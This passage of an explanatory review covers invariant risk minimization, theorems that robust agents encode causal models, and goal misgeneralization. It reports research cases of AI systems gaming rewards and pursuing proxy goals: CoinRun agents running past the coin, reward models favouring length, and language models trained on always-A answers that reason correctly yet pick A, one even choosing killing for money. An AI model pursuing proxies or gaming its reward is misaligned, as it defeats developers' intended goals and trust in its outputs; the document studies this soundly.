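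On images built from the failure case, ordinary training scored 73.3%, IRM 76.8% and the new method 83.7%, out of a best possible 90%. The variance penalty without IRM's own penalty scored 82.9%, so it accounted for most of the improvement.

### The comparison with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, later ran the comparison that did most to lower expectations of it. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment for testing. They gave every method the same amount of tuning and chose the settings in three ways. The table gives the average accuracy in the held-out environments, in percent.

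| Basis for choosing the settings | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other data from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method's overall average beat ordinary training's by more than one percentage point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. They credit the strong performance of ordinary training to larger networks, careful tuning and random alterations of the training images, such as cropping and colour changes. They do not claim that better methods are impossible.

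On the coloured digits, IRM had a clear advantage when the researchers chose settings using the test environment, but none when they chose them by accuracy in the training environments. Networks that use colour are more accurate in training, so choosing settings by training accuracy works against the purpose of the penalty. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracy on the reversed colours separately, with 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM and 59.9% for its own method.

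The other six datasets are a weaker test of what IRM was designed to do. Some of the changes they test, such as going from photographs to sketches, affect what the images look like but probably not which label an image should get. Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted ordinary training would do well in such cases, because people label the images by looking at them, in much the same way everywhere. They expected more from IRM when the labels come from another source, as when X-ray images are labelled with biopsy results.

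IRM sometimes did worse than ordinary training. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later compared them on five of the image datasets and reports an average accuracy of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM, mostly because IRM lost seven points on one dataset. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties like IRM's hurt by increasing the training error. It proposes choosing the solution with the smallest penalty from among those with the lowest possible training error. This is sensible when the most accurate predictor can also be a stable one. It would not help with the coloured digits, where ignoring colour lowers training accuracy from about 85% to 75%.

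The results for Pareto IRM are more encouraging and show that invariance penalties can help on real data. Chen and colleagues tested it on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts. It had the best average rank of nine methods and beat ordinary training on four datasets. The largest gain was on a dataset of online comments, where accuracy on the worst-off group rose from 56.0% to 75.2%. Plain IRM had the worst average rank and did worse than ordinary training on five of the six datasets.

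### Stable effects and unstable causes

Arjovsky and colleagues treat invariance as the main feature of causation. They call an intervention valid if it leaves the average effect of the target's direct causes unchanged, and they state that a predictor is invariant across *all* valid interventions if and only if it uses just those causes. But no dataset contains all such interventions, and with fewer of them an effect of the target can look as stable as a cause.

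The river example shows this if each variable has its own noise level, as in the version by Lu and colleagues. Suppose the environments differ only in how much the upstream level X1 varies, while the noises in Y and X2 both keep a variance of 1. The best weights on X1 and X2 are then 0.5 and 0.5 in every environment. IRM would therefore use the gauge, X2, even though it is an effect of the river level, and would predict well until something happened to the gauge. In the same way, a barometer predicts storms equally well in every town where nobody tampers with it, so comparing those towns would never show that barometers don't cause storms.

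An invariant feature can also be an effect of the target. In the two-signal problem, Kamath and colleagues draw the label Y first and generate both signals from it, so the stable signal X1 is an effect of Y. As with heat and ice cream sales, a model with the causal direction reversed would fit the data equally well, and which direction is right makes no difference for prediction.

Conversely, a real cause can be an unstable predictor. For example, if one town closes its beach on hot days, heat will predict drownings differently there than in other towns. Peters and colleagues guarantee invariance only for the full set of direct causes, not for indirect causes or an incomplete set.

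Some stable relations have no obvious causal direction. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas under a wide range of conditions without identifying one of them as the cause. They see it as an advantage that invariance doesn't require a causal direction. This helps a system that only has to predict, but a system that has to choose what to change also needs to represent which variables cause which. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents concerns this second kind of system.

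### Broad pretraining and reward models

Large models train on data from a very wide range of sources, so ordinary training may now achieve much of what IRM was meant to do. Arjovsky and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this, noting that if some predictor is exactly right in every environment, ordinary training on enough environments can find it. For example, if the training images show cows on beaches, in snow and in barns, relying on grass to recognize cows does little to improve a network's accuracy.

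This argument fails in the river example, where no predictor is exactly right and pooling more environments only changes the average value of s. If that average is 2.5, the gauge gets a weight of 0.71 whether the data come from two environments or two thousand. Breadth removes a spurious feature when the training data contain enough cases where the feature fails and the model can also find something better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz varied the training method but not the range of sources, so their comparison doesn't settle how much breadth helps.

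Neither breadth nor IRM can expose a correlation that never varies in training, such as the fixed position of the coin in the video game CoinRun. Researchers can sometimes create the variation themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text classifiers and builds training sets in which the misleading cues have different strengths. This requires knowing, or at least suspecting, which cues are misleading.

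Reward models have the same problem. They learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and they may learn to score length or style instead of quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims to make reward models rely less on such cues. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) separates out hidden variables that are free of the bias, then trains the reward model only on those. It proves guarantees for this approach and reports more robust reward models on synthetic and text data.

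Comparing environments might not be enough to find these cues. If people prefer longer answers about equally on every topic and in every country, length will pass a test for invariance. Length may stop predicting what people prefer only once developers train a language model to maximise the score, because the model can then add length without adding anything useful. That training is an intervention on length, and the original preference data include no such intervention.

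## Does robust behaviour require a causal model?

Invariant risk minimization is meant to make a system robust by steering it towards causes. Richens and Everitt asked the reverse question, whether an agent that already does well under a wide range of changes must have learned what causes what. They proved that under certain conditions it must, whatever its design or training. This had been unclear because neural networks exploit many kinds of regularity, and it seemed possible that some could cope without causal knowledge.

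The idea that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published their good regulator theorem. People often cite the theorem as proof of this idea, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it establishes much less. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby interpret as the model. But a policy of taking the same action in every state is also deterministic, and a controller can follow it without knowing anything about its environment.

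### The theorems

Richens and Everitt describe a task by a causal graph in which one variable is the agent's decision and another is the utility, a number that depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment. The agent may observe part of the environment, and its policy gives the probability of each decision for each observation. If the best possible policy has an average utility of 0.9 and the agent's policy has an average utility of 0.85, the agent's regret δ is 0.05.

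The agent faces distribution shifts caused by local interventions or mixtures of them. A local intervention replaces each value v of a variable with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. It might fix the temperature at 30 degrees, raise it by 2 degrees, or turn every yes into a no. A mixture carries out one of several local interventions, each with a given probability. Richens and Everitt chose these shifts because a researcher can define them without knowing the graph. By contrast, a shift that made Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already affected X. The agent may also lose access to some of its observations.

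The theorems rest on two main assumptions. The decision must affect the utility directly and not by way of the environment, just as a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. The best policy must also depend on the environment, since an agent that could always do best by taking the same action would have nothing to learn. In addition, the variables must include every common cause, although the agent needn't observe them all. Richens and Everitt then prove three results:

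- Optimal agents. For almost every such task, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility.
- Agents with some regret. If regret is at most δ under every shift, the policies determine an approximate causal model. The error in its probabilities is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Its graph may lack some weak arrows but has no false ones.
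- The converse. Anyone who has the true causal model can work out the best policy for each of these shifts, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret grows in proportion to the error.

"Almost every" means the same here as in the causal hierarchy theorem, so the exceptions require a precise coincidence. For example, suppose X affects only how much Y varies, and the agent cares only about Y's average. No change to X would then alter the best decision, so nobody could infer from the agent's behaviour that X affects Y.

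### How a decision reveals a probability

The beach town's records can't show whether heat causes ice cream sales or sales cause heat. Suppose an agent guesses each day whether the stall will make sales, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't observe the weather or the stall, but a researcher tells it that with probability p something makes the day hot, and otherwise the council shuts the stall. This shift is a mixture of do(H = 1) and do(S = 0).

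If heat causes sales, the stall makes sales on a hot day with probability 0.8. Guessing "sales" then earns 0.8p on average, and guessing "no sales" earns 1 − 0.8p. The two are equal when p = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A researcher who doesn't know the 0.8 can raise p gradually, see an optimal agent change its guess at 0.625, and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

If sales cause heat, making the day hot leaves the probability of sales at 0.5. Guessing "no sales" earns 1 − 0.5p, which is better for every p below 1, so the agent never changes its guess. The best behaviour therefore depends on which graph is right, even though the two couldn't be told apart from passive records. An agent can't be sure of behaving optimally here unless its training or design identifies the right graph.

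The same method can recover causal relations further upstream. Suppose clear skies make a day hot with probability 0.9, and the stall makes sales with probability 0.2 on a cool day. Under clear skies, the probability of sales is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the researcher replaces "something makes the day hot" with "something clears the sky", the agent's guess will flip at 0.5/0.74, or about 0.676. The researcher already knows the 0.8 and can find the 0.2 in a similar way, so the only unknown is the 0.9. The full proof works backwards from the utility like this, one variable at a time, while interventions hold the others fixed. A single yes/no decision can therefore reveal causal relations among variables that the agent never sees.

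An agent with some regret may change its guess slightly too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.05, it could switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, so the researcher's estimate of the true value, 0.8, could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the possible error. If the true probability of sales were 0.80 on hot days and 0.78 on cool ones, the agent might switch at the same point for both, and the researcher could not detect the arrow from heat to sales.

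In very small tasks, even a mediocre agent can reveal a lot about causal structure. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random tasks with two hidden variables, where the researcher had to work out from the agent's behaviour which variable caused the other. When the agent's regret could be as much as 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the method still found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

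### Telling the agent about the shift

In these theorems, the agent receives a description of each shift. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, but she knows about the treatment and must work out how it affects their diseases and symptoms.

They argue that this premise doesn't weaken their result. Coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, because an agent that does well without a description of the change could ignore the description if given one. Any knowledge that the easier task requires is therefore also necessary for the harder one. This is logically correct, but few agents could do well without the description. In the beach task, an agent that observes nothing can't tell that p has risen from 0.6 to 0.65, so it can't keep its regret low for every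 p.

Real systems often have to notice a change for themselves. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that receive no description of the change and must rely on memory. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a sufficiently good agent must reach that state with different memories in each environment.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to identical-looking junctions in two buildings, and must turn left in one and right in the other. A wrong turn reduces its reward by 10, and its average reward is at most 1 below that of the best policy. If every good route passes through the junction and we ignore discounting, the distributions of the robot's memories in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

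However, the robot may need to remember only the colour of the carpet at the entrance. The colour correlates with the building's layout but is not a model of it, and it would mislead the robot if somebody changed the carpets. To recover how each building works from the robot's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the value of each action for a set of extra goals. These goals test predictions about the next state.

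A causal model is useful for coping with unknown shifts. The agent in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats these shifts as interventions on a causal model and tracks the probability of each combination of state and shift. But this agent has a causal model from the start, so the method shows how to use one but doesn't show that every agent needs one.

### The number of shifts

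The agent must also do well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. These mixtures can produce any probability distribution over those variables, so no practical test could cover them all.

An agent that faces fewer shifts can manage with less causal knowledge. The temperature forecaster in the beach town needs only two numbers, but if its thermometer broke, it would need to know more, such as how common hot days are. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to a smaller set of shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

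Their result also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a classifier learns from a huge number of examples of X and Y, and must then handle known changes to either one. The best predictions may depend on whether X causes Y or Y causes X, which can't be determined from the examples alone. No training method can then guarantee low regret without further data or assumptions that reveal the direction. Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem, and it applies to invariant risk minimization as much as to ordinary training.

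### Actions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to agents that change their environment, as a robot does and a weather forecaster doesn't. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that an action affects the outcome through the environment, as when a driverless car changes lanes and slows the traffic behind it.

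Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm that uses the same flip points. In one example, the agent's decision flips at a probability of 5/7, from which the algorithm calculates an unknown probability of 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. The agent must be optimal, and the researcher must already know which variables the decision directly affects and what else affects those variables. Under these conditions, the algorithm recovers the rest of the graph, and the probabilities for every variable except those the decision directly affects.

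To predict what a robot will do to a factory, we would particularly like to know how its actions change the things they directly affect, but the algorithm doesn't recover the probabilities of those effects. The shorter paper also doesn't cover agents with some regret, which it leaves to later work.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model of an environment it shares with other agents. Anyone who has that model can then work out the best policies for the other agents, even if they are not robust.

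### One known utility or many goals

The researcher in the beach example knew what the agent was trying to achieve. Suppose instead that a correct guess of "no sales" earned 2, and the researcher didn't know this. The agent would switch when 0.8p = 2 × (1 − 0.8p), or p = 0.833. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the stall makes sales on 60% of hot days. Misjudging the agent's goal thus leads the researcher to misjudge its causal knowledge, which is a serious difficulty when nobody is sure what goal a system has learned.

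Richens and Everitt keep the utility fixed and change the environment, whereas Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one environment. They assume the agent can see the full state of the environment and get from any state to any other. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

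Suppose a warehouse robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7. A researcher gives it a choice of two goals, both of which require pushing the door ten times. One is met if the door opens at most r times, and the other if it opens more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. The probability of at most six openings is 0.35, so when r = 6 the robot should bet on more than six. The probability of at most seven is 0.62, so when r = 7 it should bet on at most seven. From this switch, the researcher learns that the door opens with a probability of about 0.64 to 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would be about 0.694 to 0.704.

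Richens and colleagues prove that a researcher can estimate every transition probability P this way, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with goals of depth 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Even if the robot succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.09. So an agent that often fails at long tasks must still know a lot about its environment. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a 0.001 probability of causing an accident, the error bound for δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times that probability, so an agent could be competent by this standard without knowing that the accident is possible.

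Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a model. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state next. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could recover the probabilities themselves from an optimal agent of this kind, because its choices put no useful limit on any particular one.

They also tested whether a model can still be recovered from agents that violate the assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely on at least some goals. Their formula gives no guarantee for these agents, but the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and improved as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

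Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose an agent knows, for each action it could take, how likely each combination of heat and sales is tomorrow. It can plan for any goal that involves heat and sales without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only when something outside its control changes one of them. An AI system that can carry out many different instructions may therefore still be unprepared for a change in its environment.

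### Good performance on average

Real systems seldom do well on every goal, and many choose partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows for both. The agent again chooses between two opposite bets, such as whether the door will open often or rarely, but its regret only has to be low on average over a set of such tests.

The proof depends on how costly a wrong bet is. If m is the distance between an event's probability and 0.5, and w is the agent's probability of betting the wrong way, then its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

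δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent with a regret of 0.05 bets the wrong way less than 7% of the time on an event with probability 0.8. With the same regret, it could bet the wrong way 65% of the time on an event with probability 0.52. Low regret therefore requires an agent to know about outcomes that are clearly likely or unlikely, but not about those whose probability is near 0.5.

When the agent can see the full state and each of its actions amounts to an intervention, a researcher can recover approximate values of P(s′ | s, do(a)), which belong to the second of Pearl's three levels. Nayebi also proves that this information doesn't in general determine counterfactuals. For example, an agent could act perfectly in both of the beach towns with different rules for drownings on cool days, and we couldn't tell from its policy which rule was true. We therefore can't infer just from a system's skill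 at choosing actions that it knows who or what was to blame for a past accident.

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't see the full state. Nayebi proves that simple bets are not enough to recover probabilities in this case, because a researcher learns only which outcome the agent should expect, not how strongly. The researcher can recover the probabilities by offering a choice between betting on an event and entering lotteries with various chances of winning. If the agent prefers betting on the event to a lottery with a 60% chance, but not to one with a 70% chance, it gives the event a probability between 0.6 and 0.7.

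Nayebi emphasises that all these conclusions depend on the tests. Good performance requires an agent to make the distinctions the tests reward, and no theorem can show that it makes any others.

### Holding the information and using it

Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, because one could work out from the policy anything one could work out from the model. But someone other than the agent has to work it out. In the beach example, the researcher chooses the variables, knows the reward, varies p and does the division.

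The agent itself could be using a list in which the entry for p = 0.60 is "no sales", the entry for p = 0.65 is "sales", and so on. The list contains neither the number 0.8 nor an arrow from heat to sales. It holds the same information as a causal model, but an agent that could only look up entries couldn't say whether heat causes sales.

One reply is that no network could store such a list for a complicated environment. With 20 yes/no variables, each of which an intervention can leave alone, set to yes, set to no or reverse, there are about a trillion combinations, even before mixing them. A network that coped with all of them would have to calculate its decisions from something more compact, such as a causal model. This makes it plausible that a very robust agent would contain something like a causal model. However, this argument isn't part of the proof, and a compact method need not be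 a single tidy model. Othello-GPT, for example, tracks its board with many local rules, some of which are wrong on their own.

The recovered model also depends on which variables the researcher chooses, and the agent may divide up the world differently.

Richens and colleagues accept most of this. They write that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "world model" means. Agents that meet the conditions have one if the term covers any information from which one can work out how the environment behaves. But the theorems don't show that a network contains a world model that its other parts use, so researchers who define the term that way have to examine the network itself.

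Researchers edit a network's internal representation and check whether its behaviour changes as it should. Richens and colleagues argue that this risks circularity, because it comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. That seems too harsh. Researchers don't have to assume that the behaviour will change, and the edit can fail, as it did when they edited only one layer of Othello-GPT. The theorems apply to any agent that is robust enough but show nothing about its internals, whereas editing shows what a particular network uses, but only for the properties that researchers thought to test.

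Richens and Everitt suggest extracting readable causal models from capable systems that people don't understand. Their theorems show that a sufficiently robust system contains this information, but extracting it requires the system to respond honestly to a very large number of hypothetical shifts. The proposal therefore faces the general difficulty of getting a system to reveal the information it contains.

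### When a model fails on some shifts

The language models that tried to repair simulated greenhouses and the networks that learned taxi routes all failed in some conditions, so none of them meets the requirements of the original theorems. These systems may still have causal models, because the theorems show that an agent with low regret under every shift has one, not that an agent with high regret under some shift lacks one.

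An agent can fail for reasons other than lacking a causal model. As Richens and colleagues point out, it may know how the environment works but plan badly. It may not have noticed that the environment changed. It may also be pursuing a different goal, in which case the failure isn't evidence about its knowledge of causes. A score that counts only complete successes can also miss partial causal knowledge, such as GPT-6 Astra's in the repair tasks.

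A high average score also doesn't show that an agent is safe under any particular shift. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 over 1,000 shifts could fail completely on ten of them, and those could include the emergency it was built to handle. Nayebi's result would still imply that the agent's knowledge of the environment is good on average.

A system can also be robust to many changes and still have a poor model, as the taxi network trained on random routes did. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because random detours are a small subset of the possible changes to a city, and the network only needed to find a legal route, not the best one.

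A failure is much better evidence of missing causal knowledge if the test rules out other explanations. The agent should know exactly what has changed, its goal should be clear, and the best action should be easy to work out from the causal model. The beach task with a known p meets these conditions. If an agent keeps guessing "no sales" even though it knows that p is 0.9 and is trying to guess correctly, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't know how heat affects ice cream sales.

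## Do causal failures predict the wrong goal?

An AI system that does badly in new conditions may have lost the ability to do its task, or it may be competently pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Only the second is goal misgeneralization, and it can do more harm. For example, a delivery robot that drives skilfully to the wrong house gives the parcel to a stranger, which is worse than getting stuck and not delivering it.

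There is only weak evidence that poor causal learning makes goal misgeneralization more likely. Mistakes about what causes reward can give a system the wrong goal, but a system can also understand its environment perfectly and still pursue the wrong one. If the link were real, developers could treat failures on tests of causal reasoning as a warning sign.

### CoinRun, keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward and ends the attempt. The researchers trained a neural network on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the network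 still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without this change, the coin seems to have had some influence, because the network missed it less often than a player who could not see it and touched it only by accident on the way to the end.

The same researchers trained a network in a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The network made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed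 what it was carrying.

A system can end up with a bad goal by valuing something that caused its reward in training. For example, collecting a key helps to open a chest, and an extra key stops helping only when no chest is left for it to open. In CoinRun, by contrast, reaching the end of a level only correlates with getting the coin.

### Wrong goals, lost competence and causal confusion

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that shows the difference between losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and during training it learned to follow an expert program that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent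 skilfully followed that program past every obstacle. It kept following even though each wrong sphere reduced its reward and its past reward was one of its inputs.

Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a formal test of whether a system pursues some goal from a list of possible goals or follows a fixed program without any goal. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralization if the system earns little reward in the new conditions and its behaviour is more probable if it has a goal than if it follows a fixed program. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The test needs a list of possible goals, which makes it impractical for complicated systems.

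Shah and colleagues also require the system to be able to pursue the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little further training or a suitable prompt would make it do so. Both definitions use "goal" to describe what the behaviour achieves, so neither requires the system to have a desire or an internal representation of a goal.

Causal confusion is different from learning the wrong goal, though the two can overlap. A policy or reward model is causally confused if it depends on a correlate of the right signal instead of the signal itself. For example, a network trained to copy a lifeguard might raise the red flag whenever there is a queue at the ice cream stall. If the stall closed, the network would stop warning swimmers on dangerous days, but it wouldn't be competently pursuing some other goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in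 Offline Preference Learning*, note that earlier research mostly treated causal confusion as a reason systems fail to learn any goal-directed behaviour, although it can also lead them to the wrong goal.

### The argument for a link

The case for expecting poor causal learners to pursue wrong goals has three premises:

- Training leaves a proxy that correlates with the intended goal, such as reaching the end of the level.
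- A system that learns only correlations will adopt the proxy.
- A system that learns causes will not.

The premise about proxies is plausible. Langosco and colleagues consider proxies common in complex environments, and their experiments show that a network can learn a proxy that is imperfectly correlated with the goal. In one maze, a network trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the network still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

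It is less clear that a correlation learner will adopt the proxy. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the end of the level predict reward equally well, so correlation alone can't explain why a system would pursue the end instead of the coin. In another of the mazes, a network trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching colour instead of shape, in 89% of 102 trials. In a later maze study by other researchers, networks more often matched the shape. Neither choice is more causal, because nothing in the training data showed whether colour or shape mattered.

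A causal learner also needs evidence that separates the coin from the end of the level. When the coin is always at the end, no move the player can make will separate the two, so even an ideal experimenter couldn't discover which one earns the reward. It would have to know already, perhaps from other games, or see some levels with the coin elsewhere.

Finally, the argument assumes that a system which knows what causes reward will pursue it. Langosco and colleagues tested a CoinRun network in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them, even though the coin gave the reward. The researchers then let the player walk through the wall. If the actor had followed the critic's predictions, it would have stayed at the wall,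 but it walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent could have the wrong goal even if its critic predicted reward correctly.

Poor knowledge of the environment might even make goal misgeneralization rarer, because a system needs competence to pursue any goal. A CoinRun network that hadn't learned to avoid enemies would seldom reach the end of the level, and its failures wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization. We should therefore distinguish mistakes about how the environment works, which mainly reduce competence, from mistakes about what earns reward, which are more likely to change the goal.

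Some planning agents are a partial exception because their knowledge of the environment helps select their goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates reduce both losses of competence and goal misgeneralization, since an agent with fewer false beliefs about what it can reach is less likely to choose a problematic target.

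### A correct causal model with the wrong goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a correct causal model doesn't guarantee the right goal. The paper is mainly about whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly, but one lemma, based on the concept of goal-environment ambiguity, applies to goals in general. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every condition used for training.

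In a simplified CoinRun level, the player has time to reach either a ledge or the end of the level, but not both. The intended goal gives 1 for getting the coin, and the proxy gives 1 for reaching the end. In training, the coin is always at the end, so going there scores 1 on both goals and going to the ledge scores 0 on both. Training therefore doesn't distinguish the two goals. If a researcher intervenes and puts the coin on the ledge, going to the end still scores 1 on the proxy but 0 on the intended goal.

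An agent could have a complete and correct causal model of this game and still use it to choose whatever action best achieves the proxy. It could work out that going to the ledge would get the coin, and even that getting the coin would raise the player's score. In training, it would always go to the end and earn the maximum reward, just like an agent with the intended goal. In the test, it would go to the end again and miss the coin.

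The lemma generalises this example. Suppose a training method might produce any agent that is optimal in all the training conditions, and training is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that sometimes requires very different behaviour. The method may then produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that has a correct model of the environment and acts optimally for the wrong goal everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training, so the method might produce it.

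The table shows what could happen in the simplified game when the coin is on the ledge.

| | Goal is to get the coin | Goal is to reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model of the game | Takes the coin from the ledge | Could take the coin, but goes to the end |
| Faulty model of the game | Heads for the ledge, misjudges the jump and falls | Heads for the end and runs into an enemy |

Only the agent at the top right clearly shows goal misgeneralization. The real CoinRun network may have been somewhere between the two rows, since it could handle obstacles but may never have learned much about coins. The agent at the bottom left has the right goal but too little causal knowledge to achieve it. *AnyGoal* (2026) gives evidence that this can happen. It benchmarked world models that predict the results of actions, and the models had trouble when a new goal required familiar actions in familiar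 states but in new combinations. The paper suggests that world models need training that identifies what actions do, so that they don't rely on shortcuts from the behaviour in their training data. A planner using such a model could fail even if it had the right goal.

Richens and Everitt, who also co-wrote the new paper, had earlier proved that sufficiently robust agents must have learned a causal model. Their proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it applies equally to an agent that robustly pursues the wrong goal. Causal knowledge would make such an agent more effective at pursuing that goal.

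The lemma proves only that a wrong goal is possible. Many agents could do equally well in training, but real training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others. A method that strongly favoured the intended goal might hardly ever produce the agent in the proof. We need experiments to find out how often training produces such agents.

### Right reasoning and the wrong answer

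A language-model version of CoinRun gives some evidence that, in practice, a model can know the right answer and still choose another. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem earned the same reward as always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

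Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the answers right. After the same training with shuffled answers, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. The models had often still solved the problem. For example, one model correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then chose A.

The table shows how often, in percent, a model's reasoning reached the correct number but its final choice was wrong. "Retrained" means the researchers continued the always-A training with shuffled answers.

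| Model | Shuffled answers | Always A | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.2 |

The larger Qwen models mostly kept choosing the correct answers, as we would expect if more capable models were less likely to adopt the proxy. But the Llama model, which was also good at these problems after ordinary training, adopted the proxy almost completely. Mishra and colleagues conclude that susceptibility doesn't depend on size alone.

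The preference for A sometimes spread beyond mathematics. The researchers asked the smallest Qwen model in the table to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After always-A training, it chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Before this training, the figures were 4% and 0%. This was a single question, but swapping the options shows that the model chose based on position rather than content.

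The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about goals. Choosing A takes no skill, so it resembles a habit more than the competent pursuit of a goal. The models may have acquired this habit at the start of reinforcement learning, when they gave only a letter and no reasoning. The problems also test arithmetic rather than causal reasoning. Still, the results show that a model can work out the right answer but, after training with a misleading reward, fail to act on it.

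### Causal mistakes about reward

The link is much stronger when a system learns its reward function from examples and then pursues whatever that function rewards. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti call causal confusion in reward learning "reward confusion". The true reward depends on one feature, but the reward model learns to rely on another that correlates with it in the training data.

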